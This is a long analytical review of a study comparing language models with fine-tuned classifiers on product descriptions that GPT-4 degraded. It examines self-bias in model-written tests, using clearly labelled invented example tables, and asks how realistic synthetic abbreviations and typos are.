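The researchers conclude that a warning can make language models more robust, but only Llama 2 gained much from it. Llama 2's gain with examples came from common products, since its macro F1 on Icecat fell slightly, from 77.6% to 76.3%. It is also unclear whether the content of the warning helped. The researchers note that small changes to the prompt could noticeably change Llama 2's results, and they didn't try the warning on clean text. If Llama 2 had improved there too, the warning would have been helping for some other reason.

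An instruction of this kind can help when heavy damage has lowered a model's accuracy. Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible character after every character in each maths problem, which cut the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 95.6% to 57.5%. Telling the model to remove the noise first raised accuracy to 72.8%. GPT-4's performance on the product descriptions had fallen so little that there was little for a warning to recover.

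### Unequal conditions

Gholamian and colleagues conclude that language models are more robust than fine-tuned ones, but they tested the two under different conditions. The few-shot prompt included five retrieved training entries, and if one was nearly the same phone case, the language model could just copy its label. People also did far better on the combined variants when they had similar entries to compare. DeBERTaV3 had learned from the same training set but couldn't look anything up during the test. A useful baseline would be to pick the most common class among the five retrieved entries, without any language model, to measure how much retrieval contributed to the accuracy.

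DeBERTaV3 was also trained only on clean text. The researchers chose this setup because it is common in their business, and it is a fair test of that situation. It provides little evidence about how a fine-tuned model would perform if its developers had prepared it for abbreviations.

Other differences are harder to assess. GPT-4 wrote the variants that it later classified, which may have helped it. The language models may also have seen Icecat, a public catalogue, during their original training. The researchers reply that the perturbed descriptions are new, so a model can't have memorised them. But all the printed Samsung variants keep the model number "alc820", and a model that had memorised the catalogue could work out the class from that alone.

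The researchers trained DeBERTaV3 with five random seeds, which gave a margin of ±2.0 points on Icecat's combined variants. They ran each language model only once because of the cost. Random variation could easily explain the changes of a few tenths of a point in the warning table, but not the gap of almost 29 points between GPT-4 and DeBERTaV3.

However, the retrieved examples and the warning can't explain GPT-4's robustness. Without either, its weighted F1 fell from 90.8% to 90.2% on Icecat and from 89.9% to 89.1% on WDC-222. GPT-3.5's relative drop on Icecat was slightly smaller without examples (2.4%) than with them (3.2%). The examples raised its scores on both clean and degraded text but didn't narrow the gap between them. GPT-4 still performed worse on rare classes when the text was degraded, and its macro F1 without examples fell from 77.5% to 71.0% on Icecat.

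Llama 2 fits the conclusion less well. On WDC-222, with examples but no warning, abbreviation alone lowered its score from 85.6% to 61.6%, a relative drop of 28%. DeBERTaV3 had a relative drop of 40% on the same text, so Llama 2 was more robust, but a developer could hardly rely on it.

Sijan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning both kinds of model on the same clean news sentences. They tested the models on automatic transcripts of news broadcasts, which contained real speech-recognition errors, and on clean sentences to which a rule-based program had added typos. Each noisy score below is the average of the two tests. The last column shows the effect of adding transcripts to the training data.

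| Macro F1 (%) | Clean text | Noisy text | Noisy text, after training with transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT Large (encoder) | 68.9 | 54.3 | 60.9 |
| XLM-R Large (encoder) | 70.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (generative) | 57.6 | 54.9 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B (generative) | 60.6 | 56.6 | 62.3 |

The encoders lost much more, as DeBERTaV3 did. But XLM-R Large started so far ahead that it still had the best score on noisy text, so choosing the model with the smallest drop would have meant choosing a worse classifier. (The scoring required models to mark the exact boundaries of the key word, which may have put the generative models at a disadvantage.)

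Training on noisy text helped mainly with the kind of noise in the training data. BanglaBERT Large rose from 58.3% to 69.4% on transcripts but only from 50.3% to 52.4% on typos. Similarly, Belinkov and Bisk's translation system learned to handle keyboard typos but not human mistakes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for Laya, an encoder-based model that chooses from a list of options supplied with each request. In exploratory runs, training with typing noise raised Laya's accuracy on noisy text without lowering it on clean text. DeBERTaV3 would probably have lost less accuracy if its training data had included abbreviated descriptions, but Gholamian and colleagues didn't try this.

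### Newer models

Most of the later studies use rule-based noise, so they are more direct evidence of how robust language models are in general than of how classifiers perform on text that a language model has degraded.

Ganesh and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters on intent classification, the task of working out what a user wants, such as setting an alarm. The models chose from 60 intents without seeing any solved examples. A rule-based program added typos to 500 requests. Among the 28 models that scored above 30% on clean text, the typos lowered scores by 1.3 to 25.9 points.

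| | Clean accuracy (%) | Points lost to typos | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4 | 1.3 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2 | 6.9 | 11% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8 | 11.7 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8 | 25.9 | 50% |

These four models are about the same size, yet their relative drops differ by more than those of GPT-4 and DeBERTaV3, so being a language model doesn't guarantee robustness. The DeepSeek model may be a special case, since it is trained to reason before it answers and the test allowed only 20 tokens of output. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest score on clean text, but typos lowered its score to 60.1%, close to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 61.1%. The test used only one random set of typos and 500 requests, so a one-point difference doesn't show which model is better.

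The effect of typos also depends on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models in 12 languages, using a rule-based program that imitates keyboard slips. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' scores barely fell when classifying whether one sentence follows from another. Scores fell much more on maths problems that need several steps of reasoning. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved the scores of the Gemma and Qwen models but left the gap between clean and noisy text nearly unchanged, as with GPT-3.5 on the product descriptions.

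On health text, the ranking was almost the opposite of the product study's. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) compared BlueBERT, a fine-tuned encoder, with a GPT model and a Llama model, each given five examples. Rule-based programs added typos, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, or removed words. Scores rose or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons. They fell by more than half in 15, of which 12 were GPT's and none were BlueBERT's. The 270 comparisons overstate the amount of evidence, because they count several measures of the same test separately. Even so, the fine-tuned encoder avoided the worst failures, though these tasks had only two or three classes and were far easier than choosing among 370.

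Removing words hurt performance the most in Joshi's study, whereas DeBERTaV3 handled amputated text better than abbreviated text. The results probably differ because different words were removed. Joshi's program removed a set share of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, up to half of all words, and was not instructed to keep the important ones. Noise also helped in some cases. The model misclassified one abstract about gallbladder cancer as a neoplasm instead of a "digestive system disease" until the noise affected words such as "cancer".

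The study by Ahmed and colleagues is the closest recent parallel to the product study, because a language model wrote its variants. They tested small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on the rewritten network requests, including invalid ones that a model should reject. Accuracy on valid requests (measured by F1) fell in 14 of 16 combinations of model and prompt, by up to 9.4 points. The rejection rate for invalid requests fell in 15 of 16, by up to 18.8 points. The chattier version made broken requests look normal, and the hurried list made contradictions harder to spot.

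Solved examples reduced the losses here, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' tests. One of the three examples showed a contradictory request, which may have taught the models what to reject. The product study has no equivalent task, because every description in it has a correct class and the prompt requires the model to output one. A customs system would also need to recognise descriptions that are too poor to classify.

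Many systems use a confidence threshold. The classifier decides alone when the probability it assigns to its prediction is high enough, and a person handles the rest. Brom and Weigang found that a threshold chosen to guarantee a certain accuracy on clean text no longer did so on text with ordinary typing noise. More wrong answers then go unchecked. Thomson Reuters avoids relying on such a threshold by showing users each predicted class as a suggestion they can accept, change or reject.

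## Does the model that writes the test favour itself?

GPT-4 scored highest on the degraded product descriptions, but it had also written them, which could have helped it in two ways. First, "mobile" can be shortened to "mob.", "mbl" and other forms, and the form GPT-4 is most likely to write may also be the one it is best at expanding. Second, GPT-4 amputates a description by keeping the five words it rates as most important. If it relies on the same words when it classifies, the words it needs are still there, while another classifier may have depended on a word that was removed. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could have benefited too, because models trained on similar text may share these tendencies.

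Self-bias is the extra score a model gets on a test because it wrote the test. Two studies from 2025 measured it, but neither tested abbreviation or amputation, so their figures are only a rough guide to how large it might be in the product study.

### How large is self-bias in other tests?

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven language models write questions and answer keys, then ran all seven on every test. A high score on one's own test may only mean that the test is easy, so they divide it by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. They then subtract the same ratio for a test written by people:

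$$\text{self-bias}=\frac{\text{score on own test}}{\text{average score on that test}}-\frac{\text{score on human test}}{\text{average score on human test}}$$

If the reference models average 60% on both tests, and a model scores 60% on the human-written test and 66% on its own, its self-bias is 66/60 − 60/60 = 0.10. The seven models' average self-bias was about 0.10 in maths and a little over half that in language understanding.

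To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time. To measure the effect of wrong labels, they kept the human questions but used the model's own answers as the key. For style, they had the model paraphrase the human questions and kept the human key. For the choice of questions, they used the model's questions but had a different model, o3-mini, stand in for people by rewording and answering them.

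| | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Total self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |

(The parts add up to more than the total because they come from separate experiments.) Wrong labels matter most because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it puts a wrong answer in the answer key and later gives the same answer, it gets a point, and a model that answers correctly loses one.

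The product study shouldn't favour GPT-4, because the labels came from the catalogue. GPT-4 may have made some labels wrong by removing a vital word, but there is no reason for those errors to match its own answers. The closest parallel is the style experiment, where a model also rewrote human text and the original labels were kept, and that experiment produced the smallest bias.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, and each model translated all the texts into English. Here self-bias is a model's average rank on its own texts minus its average rank on the other models' texts. First place is rank 1, so a negative number means the model ranked better on its own texts.

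When a separate scoring program graded the translations, self-bias was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude, so GPT-4.1 gained about a quarter of a place in a ranking of three. When the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations, the bias grew to −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55. The smaller figures are the relevant ones here because a classification test with known labels needs no grader.

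Xu and colleagues trace the bias to repetitive writing. The models are weak in these languages and reuse a few patterns of their own. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara got stuck repeating the same words, and Gemini was slightly better than the other two at removing this repetition in translation. When the models wrote in English and translated into the other languages, the bias from writing the test nearly vanished (0.02, 0.05 and −0.08). That is mildly reassuring for English product descriptions, although shorthand may leave more room for a model's own patterns than ordinary prose does.

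*Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) provides the closest evidence on classification. Six models wrote user requests for given intents, then classified their own and one another's requests. On a dataset with seven intents, no model's advantage on its own requests exceeded 0.02 on a scale where a perfect score is 1. On flight enquiries with 17 intents, the advantage was 0.11 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for GPT-4o-mini, but 0.06 or less for the other four. The models wrote these requests from scratch, so requests that didn't fit their intents could have added to the bias.

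### Does more varied text reduce it?

Xu and colleagues took each set of 200 texts and selected the 50 that overlapped most with the model's other texts and the 50 that overlapped least. On the texts that overlapped least, self-bias shrank from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1. For Claude, it went from −0.21 to slightly above zero.

Varying the wording helped less in the other study. When Yuan and colleagues used randomly chosen models to paraphrase the questions, self-bias fell from 0.121 to 0.107 in maths and from 0.080 to 0.076 in language understanding, but didn't fall in commonsense reasoning. Combining this with better labels and a wider choice of topics brought the maths figure down only to 0.100. Pooling questions from several generators then cut it to 0.022. Much of that last drop is presumably dilution, because each model's own questions now make up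 only part of the test.

GPT-4's product variants already cover a wide range of subjects because they start from thousands of different catalogue entries. But if GPT-4 always shortens "mobile" to "mob.", adding more catalogue entries for phone cases won't make the abbreviations more varied, though adding a second or third generator might.

### What this means for the product study

The table shows relative drops in weighted F1 from clean text to the combined variants. Gholamian and colleagues published the figures for prompts that included the warning about missing and shortened words. The figures without the warning can be calculated from their scores and are fairer to compare with DeBERTaV3, which received no warning.

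| Relative drop (%) | Icecat, with warning | Icecat, without | WDC-222, with warning | WDC-222, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | – | 30.9 | – | 36.9 |
| Llama 2, five examples | 3.4 | 6.6 | 15.8 | 24.6 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | 2.9 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote none of the variants, yet their performance on Icecat dropped far less than DeBERTaV3's. GPT-4's self-bias therefore can't explain the whole gap between language models and DeBERTaV3. GPT-3.5 is slightly weaker evidence for this, because it comes from the same company as GPT-4 and may shorten words in similar ways. Meta's Llama 2 avoids that problem, but its result on WDC-222 without the warning was not very far from DeBERTaV3's.

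The ranking among the language models is less certain. Yuan and colleagues measured a style effect of 0.006 to 0.021 of the average score. On Icecat's combined variants, where the three language models averaged about 93%, that would be roughly 0.6 to 1.9 points. Without the warning, GPT-4 lost 2.4 points and GPT-3.5 lost 3.1. A self-bias the size of the style effect could account for most or all of that 0.7-point difference, but it would be too small to explain Llama 2's loss of 6.3 points or DeBERTaV3's loss of 30.2.

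On Icecat, macro F1 fell by a relative 7.9% for GPT-3.5 and 8.5% for GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 was more robust by this measure. GPT-4 still scored higher on both clean and degraded text, and self-bias can't have affected its lead on the clean descriptions. A developer would have good reason to choose GPT-4 for its accuracy, but little evidence that it handles shortened text better than GPT-3.5.

### Separating the effects

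In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, GLM-5.1 scored 71.9 on tasks from its own model family and 46.4 on the rest, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18.5 points lower on its own family's tasks. The average difference across models was only half a point. All these figures compare scores on different tasks, so GLM's family may just have written easier ones. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing a family's models with other models on the same test, and reports almost no bias. This method can still miss bias, because a weak family could have an advantage on its own test and score no better than stronger rivals.

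A crossed design deals with both problems. Every generator shortens the same clean descriptions under the same instructions, and every classifier labels every set of variants. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, models A, B and C each write a set of variants and classify all three sets.

| Invented accuracy (%) | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
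| Variants by A | **95** | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Variants by B | 88 | **89** | 81 | 86 |
| Variants by C | 84 | 82 | **80** | 82 |

A scores 9 points higher on its own variants than on the other two sets (95 against an average of 86). B scores 3 points higher on its own, and C scores 3 points lower. A's variants are easy for all three models and C's are hard for all three, so these gaps don't by themselves show that A favours itself or that C does the opposite.

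Maheshwari and colleagues remove this difference in difficulty by subtracting each test's average score. If $s_{gc}$ is the score of classifier $c$ on variants from generator $g$, and $\bar{s}_g$ is the average score of all classifiers on those variants, the adjusted score is $d_{gc}=s_{gc}-\bar{s}_g$. A model's self-bias is its adjusted score on its own variants minus its average adjusted score on other models' variants.

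| Invented adjusted score | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants by A | **+5** | 0 | −5 |
| Variants by B | +2 | **+3** | −5 |
| Variants by C | +2 | 0 | **−2** |
| Self-bias | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 | −2 − (−5) = 3 |

All three models have a self-bias of 3 points, which is enough to change the ranking. A leads B by 2 points on C's variants, which neither of them wrote. A also leads on its own variants, but B leads on the ones B wrote.

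The subtraction assumes that a harder test lowers every classifier's score by about the same amount. This may not hold for abbreviations, since heavy shortening could hurt a weak model much more than a strong one. It would help to choose generators that shorten text about equally, or at least to compare test sets with similar numbers of missing and shortened words.

A real study would also need more than three models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tests whether such an advantage could be due to chance by reassigning which generator counts as each model's "own" and recalculating the bias every time. Three models allow only six assignments, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six, whereas five models allow 120 assignments. Adding models helps more than adding examples. By Żatuchin's estimate, a study with five models and 200 trials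 per cell has a 66% chance of detecting a 5-point advantage. Increasing the trials to 3,000 per cell raises that to 85%, while using eight models with 200 trials raises it to 86%. Detecting an advantage of only a point or two, which is what the style experiment suggests, would need an even larger study.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), six models condensed long passages into a mixture of abbreviations, symbols and foreign words, far more compressed than a shipping record. Each model then answered questions using every model's version. The models averaged 82.8% on their own versions and 83.2% on the others', so there was no sign of self-bias. Which model wrote the version mattered much more, with the six models averaging 92% on GPT-5.4's versions and 72% on Kimi's.

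But university students lost accuracy on this shorthand, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still did well. Language models may therefore share an ability to read one another's shorthand, and a table that pairs language models only with each other can't reveal an advantage they all have. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) found that model-written versions of two reading tests were easier for language models than the human-written originals. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) found that search systems of all types tended to score higher on model-written queries than on real ones. Systems based on GPT seemed to gain most from GPT-4's queries, but the study had only 18 of those.

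Detecting a shared advantage in the product test would require people to shorten the same descriptions, and the table would also have to include the fine-tuned classifier's scores on both sets of variants. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A scores 88% on B's variants and 78% on the human ones, while the fine-tuned classifier scores 62% on both. A's lead is then 26 points on B's variants and 16 on the human ones. The 10-point difference would come from something in B's variants that helps A but not the fine-tuned classifier.

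## What supports the claim that the variants resemble real user data?

Gholamian and colleagues call their GPT-4 variants "synthetic yet highly realistic". The table lists their evidence and what each item compares the variants with.

| Evidence | Icecat | WDC-222 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts helped design the perturbations | no figures | no figures | Their knowledge of company records |
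| Reviewers found the variants plausible | no figures | no figures | Their idea of a real record |
| Annotators restored abbreviated words | 80% | 85% | The original words |
| Annotators classified combined variants | 72% (clean text: 76%) | 67% (clean text: 72%) | The correct classes |
| Similarity in meaning, combined variants | 0.848 | 0.843 | Clean text |
| Divergence in length, combined variants | 0.20 | 0.07 | Clean text |

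Only the first two rows relate to real user data, and neither includes a number. The other four measure how readable the variants are or how close they are to clean text.

### Experts and reviewers

The choice of perturbations is the best-supported part of the claim, because there is little reason to doubt that clerks shorten some words and leave others out. Gholamian and colleagues had seen abbreviated and incomplete descriptions in Thomson Reuters' records, and used expert knowledge to match the perturbations to those descriptions. They also cite earlier work on assigning tax codes that found similar problems in product descriptions.

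It is less clear how many words clerks shorten, which ones they drop, or how often a record has both problems. The numerical limits in the prompts may not come from real records. The stated reason for the abbreviation prompt's 20% cap is that the reader wouldn't understand the description otherwise. That is a good reason if the test set needs to be readable, but real clerks have no such limit.

Reviewers then judged the variants realistic and plausible. The study doesn't report how many reviewers took part, how many variants they rejected, or whether they had real records for comparison. Even unanimous approval wouldn't show that the test set as a whole resembles real data, because people judge plausibility one text at a time. "Samsung alc820 mob. phone case" could easily be a line in a shipping document. But a test set in which nearly every description has one easily read abbreviation might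 be nothing like a day's real records, where half could be intact and a few nearly unreadable.

### Can people still read the variants?

In a more formal check, annotators tried to write out the abbreviated words in 100 randomly chosen descriptions from each dataset. They found the full form 80% of the time on Icecat and 85% on WDC-222. These figures aren't evidence of realism without a comparable figure for real shipping records, because GPT-4's abbreviations could be harder or easier to decipher than real ones.

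Annotators also classified the descriptions. Their accuracy was 4 points lower on the combined variants than on clean text for Icecat and 5 points lower for WDC-222, while DeBERTaV3's accuracy fell by about 31 points on both datasets. This suggests that most of the variants still contain enough information for a better classifier to handle them. The evidence is rough, because with 100 descriptions per dataset, drops of 4 or 5 points could be due to chance, and the annotators had already misclassified about a quarter of the clean descriptions.

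In a further test, annotators saw each combined variant alongside five similar clean descriptions and picked the closest one. The researchers then checked whether its class was correct. Accuracy rose to 97% on Icecat and 95% on WDC-222, far above the annotators' scores on clean text. Damaging a description can't make it easier to classify, so the improvement must come from the five examples. The annotators no longer had to choose among hundreds of classes, and if the variant and all five examples were phone cases, any choice would have been right.

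Gholamian and colleagues take the high scores as confirmation that the meaning of the descriptions "stays intact". But, as with the few-shot prompts, the scores were due in large part to the software that selected the five examples. Testing the annotators on clean descriptions with the same help would have shown how much the damage still affected their scores.

### Similarity in meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A model learns to produce these lists so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. A common way to compare two embeddings, $u$ and $v$, is cosine similarity:

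$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, the result is $24/25=0.96$. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Gholamian and colleagues don't name their formula, but their values are all slightly below 1, which suggests they used this one.

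The researchers averaged the cosine similarity between each variant and its clean original, and describe the combined variants as "over 84% similar" to the clean data. But cosine similarity isn't a percentage, and its scale differs from model to model. In an example from *Pretrained Models*, part of the documentation for the Sentence Transformers software they used, a question about yam plants scores 0.88 with a passage about yams and 0.70 with passages about American housing and employment law. In another example, a model closely related to the study's gives "How big is London" a score of only 0.61 with a sentence that states London's population.

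A similarity score of 0.84 might be high or unremarkable. The study's model was trained on 215 million question-and-answer pairs to match searches with relevant passages. Such a model may give high scores to two products that belong to different classes but share a brand and most of their wording, such as a phone and its case. The average similarity between such products would help a reader interpret the 0.84.

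### Difference in length

Gholamian and colleagues also counted the tokens in each description and compared the spread of lengths before and after perturbation. Their measure was Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_n P(n)\ln\frac{P(n)}{Q(n)}$$

Here $P(n)$ is the share of clean descriptions with $n$ tokens, and $Q(n)$ is the share of variants with that length. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Gholamian and colleagues treat anything up to 0.2 as a small divergence but give no source for the threshold.

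The table below uses invented figures for descriptions in three length groups. The last two columns give the divergence with the clean text as $P$ and with the field data as $P$. The variants are $Q$ in both columns.

| Invented data | Short | Medium | Long | Divergence from clean text | Divergence from field data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 20% | 50% | 30% | – | – |
| Field data | 80% | 15% | 5% | – | – |
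| Mild variants | 50% | 35% | 15% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Harsh variants | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.73 | 0.01 |

For the mild variants and clean text, the sum is $0.2\ln(0.2/0.5)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.35)+0.3\ln(0.3/0.15)\approx 0.20$. This is small by the study's threshold, even though the share of short descriptions rises from 20% in the clean text to 50% in the mild variants. The harsh variants are much further from the clean text but match the field data almost perfectly.

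Closeness to clean text supports realism only if field data are also close to clean text. Gholamian and colleagues believe they are not. They write that real product descriptions are often very short and can be "incomplete and far removed from the clean training data". If so, a low divergence could mean that the perturbations were too mild. A generator that returned every description unchanged would get a perfect score on both measures.

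In fairness, the researchers had another purpose for these figures, which was to show that small changes to the text can cause large falls in performance. The figures don't track those falls well either:

| | Similarity to clean text | Divergence in length | DeBERTaV3's weighted F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecat, abbreviated | 0.918 | 0.00 | 75.8 |
| Icecat, amputated | 0.909 | 0.18 | 85.1 |
| Icecat, combined | 0.848 | 0.20 | 67.6 |
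| WDC-222, abbreviated | 0.896 | 0.00 | 43.6 |
| WDC-222, amputated | 0.907 | 0.07 | 66.6 |
| WDC-222, combined | 0.843 | 0.07 | 46.0 |

Abbreviation had no measurable effect on the distribution of lengths, yet it hurt DeBERTaV3's performance more than amputation did. On Icecat, abbreviated text also scored as slightly more similar to clean text than amputated text did. On WDC-222, the similarity ranking matched the F1 ranking, but the two kinds of text differed by 0.011 in similarity and 23 points in F1. Neither length distributions nor similarity scores are designed to detect a single unfamiliar string, which can be enough to make a classifier fail.

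The divergence for amputated text, 0.18, is also surprisingly low. The formula gives infinity if any clean description has a length that no variant has, because $Q(n)$ is zero at that length. The study's plot of Icecat lengths runs to 80 tokens, far more than five words would normally produce. The low value suggests that GPT-4 often kept more than five words, or that the researchers smoothed the data or skipped the empty lengths. They don't explain how they handled empty lengths.

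### The case for using public data

Gholamian and colleagues left field data out of their measurements because the records in which they had seen these problems are private. They used public datasets so that other researchers could repeat the work, and they argue that their method can be applied to any dataset. They limit their claim to the perturbations common in their own global trade business, and acknowledge that real text can contain others, such as typos.

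These are reasonable points, but privacy doesn't fully explain the missing comparison. Thomson Reuters could have published aggregate statistics, such as the share of records with five words or fewer, without revealing any individual record. It tested its classification system on millions of records, so it had enough data to do this. The public data also limit how realistic the variants can be. Apart from the words that GPT-4 changed or removed, everything in the variants comes from the product datasets, and the products are all computers and electronics.

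### Perturbations collected from human writing

A more direct way to get realistic perturbations is to collect ones that people have written. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) extracted more than 600,000 from 18.3 million texts, including Reddit posts, Wikipedia comments and search queries. Their program, ANTHRO, gives each word a code based on its sound and treats lookalike characters, such as "o" and "0", as the same. It then matches words that share a code and differ by only a few letters, such as "republikan" and "republican", or "dirrrty" and "dirty".

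Le and colleagues then checked whether the resulting spellings occur in other human writing. They had ANTHRO and three rule-based programs alter more than 3,000 offensive words, and searched for the results in 34 million comments on news sites. About 56% of ANTHRO's spellings appeared in the comments, compared with 7% of those from TextBugger, a program that imitates typos. The figure was below 0.3% for the other two programs, which use accented or lookalike characters. On Reddit, they searched for variants of only five words and counted a spelling only if at least 50 people had used it. 82% of ANTHRO's spellings and 52% of TextBugger's met that threshold, although Reddit was also one of ANTHRO's sources.

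The product study has no equivalent of this search, but a firm could run a similar one for "mob." and "brwn" in its own records. Such a search can expose perturbations that people hardly ever write. It isn't a complete test of realism, because it treats a spelling that occurs once in 34 million comments the same as one that occurs every day.

People also found ANTHRO's output more convincing than TextBugger's. Le and colleagues showed them pairs of altered texts, one from each system, and asked which one a person was more likely to have written. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ANTHRO scored 0.71 with crowd workers and 0.70 with professional annotators. Some judges informally compared the texts with real user data, either by recalling what they had seen on Reddit or YouTube or by looking up how often a word appeared on Reddit.

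ANTHRO's collection wouldn't be much use for testing a product classifier, because it comes largely from datasets of abusive or sensitive text, where people often change a spelling to get past a filter or make a political point. ANTHRO's method would also need changes. It could link "brwn" to "brown", which has the same consonants, but would probably fail to link "mob." to "mobile", because the short form lacks the "l" sound.

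Such collections also go out of date as people invent new spellings. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of more than two million human-written tokens, including correct spellings, designed to keep adding new ones from social media.

A real user's spelling can still look wrong when it is moved into another sentence. For *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) inserted spellings found by ANTHRO into cleaned-up public comments, changing only the word that mattered most to a toxicity classifier. Crowd workers then compared each altered sentence with the original. They approved 78.4% of the 1,707 sentences in which they had correctly located the altered word. They rejected more than 30% of the sentences in which the new spelling dropped letters, as in "stupd", the same kind of change as "brwn". Ye and colleagues also oversampled rarer kinds of spelling to make the test more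 varied. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but the mix no longer reflects how often people use each kind.

### Typos based on keyboards

Zhao and colleagues took a different approach in their tests of typing errors in 12 languages. Their program, MulTypo, generates new errors from rules that draw on research into how people type. When it replaces a letter, it uses a neighbouring key on the same row. It swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. A word's chance of getting an error is proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get one as a four-letter word. MulTypo leaves the first letter of a word unchanged because people rarely mistype it. It also avoids numbers, because changing one could alter the question, though Zhao and colleagues admit this is slightly less realistic.

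At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. MulTypo had altered half of the sentences, and a simpler program that made the same four kinds of edit but ignored the keyboard layout had altered the rest. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 for the simpler program. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic, where it scored 6.0 and the simpler program scored 6.6.

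This check is better documented than the product study's, with a comparison group and published scores, but it lacks a sample of real typing errors. Without one, it is hard to know whether 10 out of 15 is a good score, since real typos might have scored 14. Two-thirds of the sentences also had unusually high typo rates of 40% or 70%, and people found the text less natural as the rate increased.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, used MulTypo at the same rates but state that their inputs "are not intended to represent naturally occurring user writing". They call the 70% rate a severe stress test, and a prompt can contain an unrealistic number of typos even if each one is realistic. When they compared a sample of the altered prompts with the originals, they found that the meaning and key information had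 survived in 88.3% at the 10% rate, 76.7% at 40% and 63.3% at 70%.

Zhao and colleagues went further than asking for opinions. They took real errors from Wikipedia's edit history, inserted them into the same test questions, and compared the effect on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. These are its scores on maths problems:

| Share of words altered | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler program | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
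| Real Wikipedia errors | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |

At the 10% rate, MulTypo's typos are a very good substitute for the real errors. At 70%, the model's accuracy is more than twice as high with MulTypo's typos as with the real errors, and the simpler program comes much closer. The simpler program's scores were also nearer to those for the Wikipedia errors on the other four tasks at that rate. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the typos that people found more natural were the worse guide to the model's accuracy when real errors were frequent. A reviewer's opinion that GPT-4's abbreviations look plausible could be an equally poor guide to how a classifier will handle abbreviations written by a clerk.

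## How does noise written by a model differ from noise written by people?

Knowing how people shorten words helps in judging how closely GPT-4's abbreviations resemble a clerk's. For *Structured Abbreviation Expansion in Context*, Gorman, Kirov and colleagues at Google (2021) had six professional annotators shorten almost 27,000 sentences from Wikipedia by at least 20 characters each while keeping them understandable. The software let the annotators delete letters but not add or replace any, so "because" could become "bcs" but not "cuz". Every word had to keep at least one letter. In the paper's example, "the reason i went to the store" becomes "th rsn i went to the str".

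| Method | Example | Share of abbreviations |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping only vowels | government → gvrnmnt | 68.3% |
| Dropping the end of the word | volume → vol | 17.6% |
| Other, such as dropping some consonants too | background → bkgrnd | 14.2% |

The annotators shortened just over 45% of the words, and just over half of those lost a single letter, as GPT-4's "brwn" does. GPT-4's "mob." is a rarer type, since only about 3% of all the abbreviations cut two or more letters from the end. Most of the words that lost their endings lost only a final "e", as in "nativ". The form "mob." could still be realistic, because Gorman and colleagues left out sentences with names, numbers or technical jargon, which make up much of a product description, and shipping clerks may have standard short forms of their own.

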